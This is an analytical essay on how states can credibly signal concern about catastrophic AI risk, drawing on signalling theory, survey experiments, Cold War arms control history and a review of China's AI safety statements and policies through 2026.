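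The racing example can include both hostility and concern about catastrophe. In this version, a state is benign if it gains 3 from racing against a restrained rival and hostile if it gains 6. Racing creates a risk of catastrophe for everyone, even if only one state races. A concerned state counts this risk as a loss of 3, while an unconcerned state ignores it.

| State | Payoff from mutual restraint | Payoff from racing against a restrained rival | Confidence in its rival needed to hold back |
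|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, unconcerned | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| Benign, concerned | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Hostile, unconcerned | 4 | 6 | Never holds back |
| Hostile, concerned | 4 | 3 | 80% |

A hostile state that is concerned about catastrophic AI risk behaves the same way as a benign state that is not. Both would rather return restraint than exploit it, so both are trustworthy in Kydd's sense. A government can pass his test because it has no hostile aims toward its rivals, or because it has such aims but fears the AI it would have to build to pursue them.

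However, it matters whose AI a government fears. Suppose a hostile government worries about its rival's AI but thinks its own is safe. It would lose 3 whenever the rival raced, whatever it did itself, and would still get 6 from racing against a restrained rival, so it would never hold back. Official warnings about "uncontrolled AI" are therefore weaker evidence that a government will hold back if they are always about another country's systems.

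Suppose an observer thinks the four kinds of state are equally likely, and then sees a state make a concession that only the hostile, unconcerned kind would refuse. Two of the three remaining kinds are concerned, so the probability of concern rises from 50% to 67%. An observer who already knew the state was benign would learn nothing about its concern and stay at 50%. One who already knew it was hostile should now be certain that it is concerned, because a hostile, unconcerned state would have refused.

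People who think the worst of Beijing's or Washington's ambitions have the most reason to interpret real, costly restraint on AI by that government as fear of the technology. The restraint could have another explanation, such as a shortage of chips or a wish to gain time, but they would need evidence for it.

### Which concessions are evidence of concern

To distinguish concern about AI risk from good intentions, an observer can ask whether a benign state would make a given concession even if it thought AI was harmless, and whether a hostile state would make it if it feared AI. The answers below are judgements about typical cases.

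| Concession | Benign, unconcerned state | Hostile, concerned state | Mainly evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needing the legislature's consent for a first strike | Would make it | Would probably refuse | Intentions |
| Keeping chips abroad, to be lost after an attack | Might make it to avoid a war | Would probably refuse | Intentions |
| Holding back its own models that fail tests for loss of control | Has little reason to | Would make it | Concern |
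| Giving a rival methods for controlling AI systems | Has little reason to | Might make it | Concern |
| Limiting the size of AI models if a rival does too | Would make it if it trusted the rival | Would make it if it trusted the rival | Either |
| Opening a channel to report AI incidents | Would make it | Would make it | Neither, by itself |

Most of Patell and Guest's proposals for the United States concern intentions. They suggest, for example, that Congress should have more say before a president orders a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. This could make attacking politically harder, but the law would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI-based weapons might not meet either condition. A president who accepted such a limit would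 show some willingness to share the power to attack, but not whether he thinks an AI system could escape human control.

They also propose that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. This proposal, too, is about intentions. Paying for research to make models follow their specifications may reveal little about either trait because, as Patell and Guest point out, developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

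Giving a rival methods for controlling AI can be strong evidence of concern, because the giver benefits only if an accident in the rival's laboratories would be dangerous. A hostile state would give them only if it feared such an accident more than it wanted its rival to fail. However, a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, so a concerned state could still withhold it. The evidence is strongest when the method would do little to improve the rival's products or weapons.

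A state can start holding back its own unsafe models before there is much trust. If the models have little military value, the rival gains little from the delay, so the state does not have to be 80% sure of its rival. The delay may reassure the rival very little, since a state that is careful with consumer products can still build weapons. That matters less to an observer judging whether the state is concerned about catastrophic risk, provided that the government had no other reason for the delay.

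Some concessions can be evidence of peaceful intentions, of concern about catastrophic AI risk, or of both, depending on their terms. If the United States or China put chips under another country's control and stood to lose them only for attacking a rival, the arrangement would be evidence of peaceful intentions. If it also stood to lose them for training a model that had failed an agreed safety test, the arrangement would be evidence of concern as well. Similarly, if a state admitted foreign inspectors to a data centre, an observer would need to read their instructions to see whether they were looking for weapons work, unsafe training, or both.

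## Experiments on how signals are read

The models in the previous sections assume that receivers work out what each type of sender would do and change their beliefs accordingly, but real officials and citizens may not. Researchers have tested this by randomly varying a signal and measuring how people respond. Most of their experiments concern threats of war, and a few concern promises of peace. None of the experiments described here tested how people judge whether a government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk, so any lesson for AI depends on people reading signals of that concern in roughly the same way.

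### Whether a higher cost buys more belief

In December 2017, Quek tested the four cost mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned which mechanism each participant read about and whether the cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

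| Type of cost | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Hand-tying | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Quek concludes that each mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high, but the evidence for instalment costs is weak. If they had no effect, a difference of 0.35 or more in either direction would still turn up about 15% of the time. Quek suggests that one likely reason is that people discount future payments and payments the sender might stop making. A government that promises to fund an AI testing body for ten years may therefore get less credit abroad than you would expect from the total budget.

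For every type except reducible costs, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, because the sender could have paid more and chose not to. Participants knew the whole scale, so they could see when a sender had done this. Observers of AI policy rarely know how much a government could have done, though they can compare a safety institute's budget with its government's spending on computing.

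Reducible costs were the only kind that helped at both levels, but the experiment's design favoured them. Country X got back all it had paid if it carried out its threat, whereas a government that buys inspection equipment for an AI agreement would probably recover only part of the cost.

The ratings at a cost of 0, in the first column of the table, are another reason for caution. The four versions described the same situation there, since X bore no cost whatever it did. Yet the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, and only for reducible costs did a high cost change the rating by more than that. Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so the wording probably caused most of the gap. Reducible costs also had the lowest rating at a cost of 0, and at a cost of 10 they were hardly more convincing than hand-tying. The results are good evidence that people respond to costs a sender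 can recover by keeping its word, but not that such costs work best.

In the hand-tying and reducible-cost versions, participants knew that Country X would lose more if it failed to carry out its threat. In the other two versions, they did not learn whether paying would have been harder for a bluffing country than for a sincere one. In Spence's model, a signal can separate the two types only if this difference exists. The sunk-cost result shows that people treat a large expense as a rough sign of sincerity, but it can't show whether they would notice that an expense was equally easy for both types.

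### When receivers ignore an informative signal

A survey about imaginary countries can't show whether people read signals correctly, because nobody knows whether Country X was bluffing. In an earlier experiment, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek had participants play a signalling game for money, online and in a laboratory at MIT. Quek assigned each sender high or low resolve, and so knew which threats were sincere. Senders could pay a small sunk cost to back up a threat. Given the payoffs, the game had only one equilibrium, a separating one, in which receivers should have been able to infer a sender's resolve with certainty from whether the sender paid.

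Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, so payment carried some information about the sender. But receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. When a threat came without a payment, 51% of receivers gave way online and 56% did in the laboratory.

If governments make the same mistake over AI, one could delay its own models, assume that it had shown its concern, and read a rival's lack of response as hostility. The rival might not have realised that the delay was a signal. However, the sunk cost in these games was only 2 on the same ten-point scale, and the later survey suggests that a larger one might have had more effect.

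### Legislators and ordinary citizens

Students and online workers may read signals differently from the people who make foreign policy. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on decision-makers from the Israeli parliament and on members of the public. Hand-tying and sunk costs both affected how resolved each group thought a state was. This makes surveys of the public more useful than they might seem, although Israeli politicians have unusually long experience of military threats and no experience of judging whether a rival fears AI.

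The legislators also differed in how credible they found a signal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on how much military or political experience they had. A government trying to show that it takes AI risk seriously may therefore get a different response to the same action after an election abroad.

### When receivers already distrust the sender

Reassurance is most useful when the receiver is suspicious, so it matters whether suspicious people respond to it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinion further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated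 scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and dismiss evidence that doesn't.

Under Bayes' rule, a signal can have this effect when observers disagree about how likely an unconcerned state is to send it. In the first section's example, 50% of concerned states and 10% of unconcerned states would pass a binding rule. If two observers accept those figures and put the probability that a state is concerned at 10% and 70%, seeing it pass the rule moves them to 36% and 92%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 56. If the first observer instead thinks that 40% of unconcerned states would pass the rule, that observer moves only to 12%, and the gap grows to 80 points.

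Such a gap does not prove bias, because the distrustful observer may have good grounds for the 40%. The observer is biased if they settle on that figure only after seeing the rule, to avoid changing their mind. Americans were also divided along party lines over the Iran deal, so some respondents may have been reacting to their own politicians as much as to Iran.

Distrust can also make people weigh hostile and friendly acts differently. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, *Quick on the Draw* found that people saw mobilising even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. Part of this asymmetry may be reasonable, since a hostile state can withdraw troops and send them back later. The asymmetry would be harder to justify for a concession that the state could not easily reverse,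 such as sharing its methods for controlling AI systems with a rival.

If the same asymmetry applies to AI, a rival could give more weight to one new military AI programme than to several years of safety rules, even though such a programme is mainly evidence of hostile intentions, not of indifference to AI risk.

### Whether audiences punish broken threats

Hand-tying works only if someone punishes a leader who breaks a commitment. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by describing a foreign military crisis to Americans. In one version the president stayed out of it, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, even though the outcome was the same.

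Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that this comparison combines two reactions. Some people dislike a president going back on his word, while others dislike him threatening force at all. When they separated the two, they found that the usual design overstates how much people care about inconsistency. Only the penalty for inconsistency ties a leader's hands. He faces disapproval of the threat itself whether or not he carries it out, which is why Quek cites their work as a sign that audience costs are not purely hand-tying.

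Two experiments tested how Chinese citizens judge their government's conduct in international disputes. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that respondents disapproved more of inaction in territorial and maritime disputes if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston studied how Beijing might retreat from a crisis despite a nationalist public. They found that some justifications, such as an appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation, made retreat less unpopular.

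These results are evidence that an authoritarian government can lose public support at home for breaking its word. They also show ways it can avoid or reduce that penalty. If the same holds for AI, a specific public commitment would bind Beijing more than a general one, and Beijing could reduce the penalty for a reversal by choosing how to explain it to a public whose news it largely controls. Surveys of citizens can't measure how senior officials would react, and those officials are better placed than citizens to remove a Chinese leader.

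### Whether audiences punish broken promises of restraint

AI commitments are mostly promises to hold back. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) reports mixed evidence on whether the public punishes its own leaders for breaking such promises. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and Quek found a similar penalty in 2017. But when Takei and Paolino repeated Levy's experiment in 2023, they could not reproduce the result. They suggest that the penalty may depend on time and context.

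Voters might not punish leaders at all for breaking promises about AI. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

Foreign audiences may be a better source of punishment. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), asked 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to advise their government in an imagined crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China says it wants peaceful relations but threatens to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refuses.

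Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide another island chain, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. The experiment also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region. Respondents then judged whether China would challenge American forces even if it got the islands.

A record of keeping the Vietnamese deal made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority made the assurance less believable, but only by about half as much as it made the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues found no sign that the value of a good record depended on which country was stronger.

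A government that leads in AI would probably face the same problem. The further ahead it gets, the less others will believe that it would use its lead with restraint, and the more it needs a record to point to. Patell and Guest draw on this experiment to argue that such a record can make a rival more inclined to trust the state, and that it gives the state a reputation it would lose by breaking its word. But keeping a deal over islands is weak evidence of how a state would behave with far greater power.

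In this experiment, the China that broke its deal had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than to the broken deal. Takei separated the two in a survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024 by varying whether the same military build-up broke a promise. Respondents read that either China or Japan would announce a massive build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint.

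Respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. Learning of the broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 and Japan's by 0.16. It also lowered the share of respondents who thought they would probably believe China by 18 percentage points. The share for Japan fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Takei connects this difference to research on group bias, which finds that people tend to blame an outsider's bad behaviour on character and an insider's on circumstances. An American observer might similarly attribute a British retreat from AI testing to economic pressure and a Chinese one to bad faith. A less troubling explanation may be that Americans saw Japan's build-up as a forced response to China's.

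The penalty was narrower than these figures suggest. Takei also measured support for the country's change of policy, willingness to work with its government, and trust in its government and in its citizens. The broken promise made a significant difference in only three of the eight comparisons across the two countries. It did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government, and the penalty was no larger for China than for Japan on any of these measures.

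If a state breaks an AI agreement, others may therefore doubt its next promise but still deal with it where their interests overlap. This helps cooperation after a breach, but it also means that a government loses less by breaking a valuable promise. Takei also notes that the experiment measured the damage from a broken promise but left open whether the prospect of such damage makes promises more credible.

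### What analysts can do about their own starting views

Analysts may make the same errors as the public, since the Israeli legislators' outlooks also affected their judgements. Analysts who already distrust Beijing or Washington are the most likely to dismiss real evidence of concern. They can guard against this by writing down, before a summit or a new law, which acts would change their minds and what share of unconcerned states would take each one. If they estimate that share at 10% beforehand and raise it to 40% after the state acts, they should be able to say what they learned in between.

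Analysts can also borrow Takei's method and change the name of the country. An analyst might think a binding rule on AI testing is just for show if China passed it, but not if Britain did. If they can't name a difference in what the two governments would gain or lose from the rule, they are probably judging the country rather than the rule.

Analysts who already trust a government face the opposite danger, because costly signals persuade them most easily. If 40% of unconcerned states would also have passed the rule in the example, the observer who started at 70% should have moved only to 74%, not 92%. Trusting analysts are also more likely to excuse inaction. If the government had a real chance to pass the rule and did not, the original figures imply that their estimate should fall from 70% to 56%. Deciding in advance what would count as a real chance makes it harder for them to avoid lowering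 their estimate.

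## Evidence from past diplomacy

Surveys about imaginary countries leave out the pressures under which governments judge real rivals. Archives, defectors and later admissions sometimes reveal what a government intended when it made a promise, so historians can compare those intentions with what observers believed at the time. Two Soviet cases are especially useful. In one, Mikhail Gorbachev gradually persuaded most of the West that Soviet aims had changed. In the other, the Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it for more than a decade.

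### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That summer, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, and he invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing and dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. The Soviet Union extended the moratorium several times but resumed testing in February 1987.

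The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also dropped a demand for limits on British and French weapons and let American inspectors into Soviet missile sites.

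In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault units equipped for crossing rivers.

| Step | What a hostile Soviet Union would have lost | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Little, because it could resume at any time | Kept testing |
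| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles aimed at Western Europe, but not its larger army there | The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, though some strategists objected |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, 1988–89 | A war it had fought for eight years to keep an ally in power | Officials had treated this as a test of Soviet intentions |
| Troop cuts, announced in 1988 | Part of its ability to launch a surprise attack on Western Europe | Welcomed them, but the next administration remained cautious |

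Western audiences changed their minds at different times. People in Western Europe warmed to Gorbachev early and tended to give him more credit for the missile treaty than they gave Reagan. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But in January 1989, about six weeks after the troop announcement, the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance.

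Applying his model of reassurance to these events, Kydd argues that Gorbachev won trust by taking steps that a Soviet government with aggressive aims would have been unwilling to take, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. The moratorium's failure and the reaction to Gorbachev's decision not to send in troops when Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989 both fit this reading.

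Costly concessions may not fully explain why American leaders came to believe the Cold War was ending. Their belief seems to have followed changes inside the Soviet Union, such as freer speech and contested elections, more closely than changes in Soviet foreign policy. Domestic reforms are also a safer first step for a state, because their value depends less on what its rival does. However, Sebastian Rosato reviews the record from 1985 to 1990 in *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his 2021 book on how great powers judge intentions, and concludes that American and Soviet leaders remained uncertain about each other.

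### Whether decline made the concessions cheap

The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the armed forces took a large share of its output. If Gorbachev needed to cut them for economic reasons, the cuts were weaker evidence of peaceful aims. In 2000, the political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth argued that economic decline gave Moscow strong reasons to retreat. They complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex models of how ideas ended the Cold War but only a few simple accounts of Soviet material incentives.

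Suppose a Western observer was 30% confident in 1988 that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. If 60% of peaceful Soviet governments and 10% of aggressive ones would have made the troop cuts, the announcement should have raised the observer's confidence to 72%. If economic trouble increased those shares to 80% and 40%, the observer's confidence should have risen only to 46%.

However, the need to save money does not explain which units Gorbachev chose. He included tank divisions and river-crossing units stationed where they would have led an invasion of Western Europe, when he could have cut the same number of troops from bases deep inside the Soviet Union. His predecessors had also not responded to stagnation in this way. The historian Jeremi Suri argues in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that a persuasive account needs both the leaders and the economic and social changes.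 *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) likewise treats the growth of trust as needing its own explanation.

The same problem will arise if a government short of advanced chips agrees to limit the size of its AI models. It may give up little by agreeing, because it could not have built larger models anyway. Observers would learn more from the parts of the offer that a shortage does not explain, such as letting inspectors see how the government uses the chips it has.

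### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it as soon as it opened for signature in April 1972, and was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official records. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people at its peak.

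In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but could not prove them. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

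Joining the convention did not distinguish honest states from dishonest ones, because it had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Honest states gave up their weapons when they joined, but a state that planned to cheat could keep its own and gain an advantage if its rivals disarmed. In the example based on Martin's model, an unconcerned government kept its word only if the chance of discovery was above 87.5%. The chance under the convention was probably far lower, since a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment to make weapons.

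The lack of inspection also kept honest members from being believed. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme. A state that really stopped a dangerous AI project could also be disbelieved, so it might want inspections of its own laboratories even if its rival refused to be inspected.

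The INF Treaty made compliance much easier to check, because each side could inspect the other's missile bases and station inspectors outside one of its missile factories. The Soviet Union was a party to both treaties, but only its membership of the INF Treaty gave other states much evidence about its conduct.

### What leaders and intelligence services noticed

Even good evidence of a state's intentions may not reach the people who decide how to respond. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on their existing theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings. Intelligence services focused on military capabilities, which they had the staff and training to track. Neither group gave costly signals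 the weight that signalling theory predicts.

Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988 and became convinced that he was a different kind of Soviet leader. Intelligence analysts, who could see that Soviet weapons programmes were continuing, remained wary for longer. Personal impressions happened to be a good guide in that case, but they misled Neville Chamberlain, who came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

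If this pattern holds for AI, a president may give too much weight to how worried a foreign leader sounds at a summit. Intelligence services will probably count chips and data centres, which show how fast a state could build powerful AI but not whether it fears the result. A safety test that delayed an important model would be much better evidence of concern, but collecting such evidence may not be anyone's job. A government that wants to judge its rivals accurately may have to assign people to look for it.

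### Alliance promises and nuclear deployments

Case studies can reflect unusual leaders, so larger datasets are a useful check. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared two ways nuclear powers try to protect friendly states: forming an alliance and stationing nuclear weapons on the friendly state's territory. They treat a formal alliance as hand-tying, because abandoning an ally would damage a state's reputation, and stationing weapons mainly as a sunk cost. Their summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, reports that they found 23 publicly known foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000 and checked whether the host countries suffered fewer attacks.

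Fuhrmann and Sechser found that countries with nuclear-armed allies were much less likely to come under attack, but that hosting nuclear weapons made no measurable difference. They conclude that in this case verbal commitments are as effective as actions. Post (2014) found a similar pattern in *Strength in Signals*, a master's thesis on military threats. Demonstrations of force with higher sunk costs did not change how crises ended, but targets complied more often when a demonstration tied the threatener's hands.

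These comparisons can't show what would have happened if states had chosen differently. Nuclear powers may have sent weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the deployments look less effective than they were. The weapons may also have been meant for allies rather than their enemies. In a dissertation on American nuclear deployments, Sorg found that they fit the aim of assuring allies better than the aim of deterring enemies. If so, they could have worked as signals to allies without making an attack less likely.

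Reiter gives another reason to doubt that hand-tying explains why alliances succeed. He argues that every alliance treaty since 1945 has been worded flexibly enough to let members stay out of a war without clearly breaking their word. On his account, alliances deter attack mainly because members can coordinate their armed forces in peacetime, which makes them stronger if war comes.

Reiter argues more broadly that leaders avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He thinks President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance bound the United States to defend South Vietnam was an exception. He finds no case since 1945 of a state giving a computer the power to start a war or deliberately creating a risk of accidental war to frighten an opponent. When leaders want to strengthen a threat, they are more likely to sink costs, which leaves them free to change course.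 If Fuhrmann and Sechser are right, this preference can lead them to choose the less effective signal.

Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, where inflexibility is unusually risky. A government that promises to hold back its AI has a similar fear of being bound by its promise while a rival moves ahead. States will therefore want national security exemptions and a right to withdraw, whether or not they are concerned about catastrophic risk. Such clauses limit what the promise guarantees, but they are only weak evidence that the government is insincere.

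### How often audience costs decided a crisis

In the survey experiments, people disapproved of empty threats. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same reaction in real crises since 1945 and found very little of it. They found no case in which a public opposed using force and then punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it, which would have been the clearest evidence of such a reaction.

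In October 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let their troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused, and British and French forces attacked, but they stopped within days under American financial pressure. The British public had been sceptical of using force, and in early November 44% thought the military action was wrong and 37% approved. After the ceasefire, 53% approved of how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. He resigned in January, mainly because of his health, but his party won a larger majority at the next election.

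The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, does not seem to have considered whether retreating would hurt Eden politically. According to one of his advisers, film of an anti-war rally in London encouraged Nasser to drop a plan to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. Democratic politics made the British threat less credible to him because he could see how many people opposed it.

President Carter suffered politically after threatening Iran over the American hostages it held from 1979. But Snyder and Borghard point out that the public had begun to demand tougher action before he made his military threats. They conclude that voters punished him for a weak and unsuccessful policy, not for breaking his word. If voters judge AI policy in the same way, a public that wants to slow AI down will punish a leader who races ahead, even one who never promised restraint. An observer may then learn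 more from public opinion about AI than from whether a leader has made a public promise.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which examined great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders rarely tried to make it harder for themselves to back down, and that opponents largely ignored such attempts.

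### The reply from selection effects

Defenders of the theory answer that the most relevant cases are missing from the historical record. Kenneth Schultz argued in 2001 that leaders who would suffer badly for bluffing avoid making threats they may not carry out. The larger the audience cost, the less often historians will see a leader incur it. Slantchev makes a related point in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a reply to Trachtenberg. If leaders choose vague words because they don't want public opinion to trap them, they must think that it can.

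He also cites the border dispute between India and China. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, kept negotiations secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The public outcry left him unable to make concessions, and China attacked in 1962, apparently convinced that India would not compromise. Snyder and Borghard also consider this the strongest case for the theory.

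Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think the reply goes too far. The theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and some leaders have failed to carry out clear threats, so historians can see what happened to them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, a 2018 study, addressed the selection problem by estimating audience costs for individual countries from a model that includes the threats leaders avoid. It found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes but discourage others from starting disputes with it, and that the overall effect is more peace. This result depends on whether the model accurately describes how leaders bargain.

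The critics' evidence makes it hard to believe that audience costs often decide crises, but it does not show that leaders ignore these costs. An observer therefore can't measure the strength of a promise about AI by counting how often leaders have been punished for breaking similar ones. The drafting may reveal more, because officials who fight to remove a deadline or a testing threshold from a text probably expect that someone would hold them to it.

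### Nationalist protest in China

Slantchev notes that Fearon's model contains nothing about democracy, and that Fearon added the link to democratic government as a working hypothesis. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) provides evidence that an autocracy can tie its hands too. When Beijing allows protests against a foreign country, it risks the crowds turning against the government. Protests become harder to stop as they grow, and a government that gives way to foreigners while its citizens are protesting may look unpatriotic.

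Beijing let large protests go ahead after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented protests after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Weiss reads the first decision as a signal of resolve and the second as a sign that Beijing wanted to protect its relationship with Washington. Foreign officials may still dismiss a protest as being for show if they think the government can end it at will.

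Nationalist protests push a government towards confrontation, so they are a poor way to guarantee restraint on AI. Resisting nationalist pressure is closer to what an AI agreement would need. If a Chinese government held back AI development while nationalists at home demanded that it overtake the United States, it would be accepting some domestic risk. A government unconcerned about an AI catastrophe would have less reason to do this, unless it got something else in return.

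### Counting missiles and counting chips

Gorbachev's most convincing concessions involved things that outsiders could count. Tank divisions leaving Eastern Europe were visible by satellite, and American inspectors could watch the destruction of missiles that would have taken years to replace. A pause in AI training is more like his nuclear test moratorium, because a government can announce a pause just after finishing a large model, when it has little to lose, and can resume training quickly.

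Chips and large data centres can be counted too, but a count does not show what the chips are used for, just as counting fermentation tanks did not show whether a Soviet factory was making vaccines or weapons. Models are harder to count, since a government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. A limit on hardware can also become less restrictive as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

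AI agreements could combine the problems of the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. A promise to dismantle a data centre could work somewhat like the INF Treaty, while a promise not to do certain research would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. The lessons about vague wording, economic pressure and domestic audiences probably apply to both kinds of promise, because they do not depend on being able to count weapons.

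When inspectors have little to count, other states may have to rely on insiders. Western governments first got a detailed account of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, from a defector, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A government would make its own cheating much harder to hide if it let its AI researchers speak freely to foreign inspectors and protected those who reported violations.

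## China's record on AI

Chinese officials have warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and Chinese companies must file their models with the state before they can legally launch them. The warnings required almost no sacrifice. Filing is expensive for companies, but it mostly serves political control. The last two columns of the table are judgements about each act, not reported facts.

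| Date | Act | Cost, and who bears it | Would an unconcerned state do it? | Other motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–26 | Leaders' and diplomats' warnings | Almost none | Probably | Influence over global rules |
| Since 2023 | Mandatory model filing | Testing and delay, for companies | Yes | Political control |
| November 2024 | Agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons | Little, for the military | Probably | Keeping the weapons under the Party's own command |
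| December 2024 | Safety commitments by 17 companies | Testing, for companies that comply | Probably | Trust from foreign customers |
| February 2025 | Launch of the AI safety association | Very little | Probably, but with a vaguer purpose | A place in international talks |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Little unless it becomes binding | Less likely | Guidance on many other AI risks |
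| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel with Washington | Officials' time | Probably | Better trade relations, fewer crises |
| November 2026 | Reported understanding on military AI | Unclear, for the military | Probably, while the terms are vague | Better relations with Washington |

### Warnings from leaders and diplomats

In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world must prevent AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI collects these and other statements,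 and argues that China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance.

The consistency of China's warnings is some evidence of concern, since a government that had invented its worries for one summit might have dropped them afterwards. But any reason an unconcerned government might have had for giving the first warning probably still applied in 2026, so the later warnings add little further evidence.

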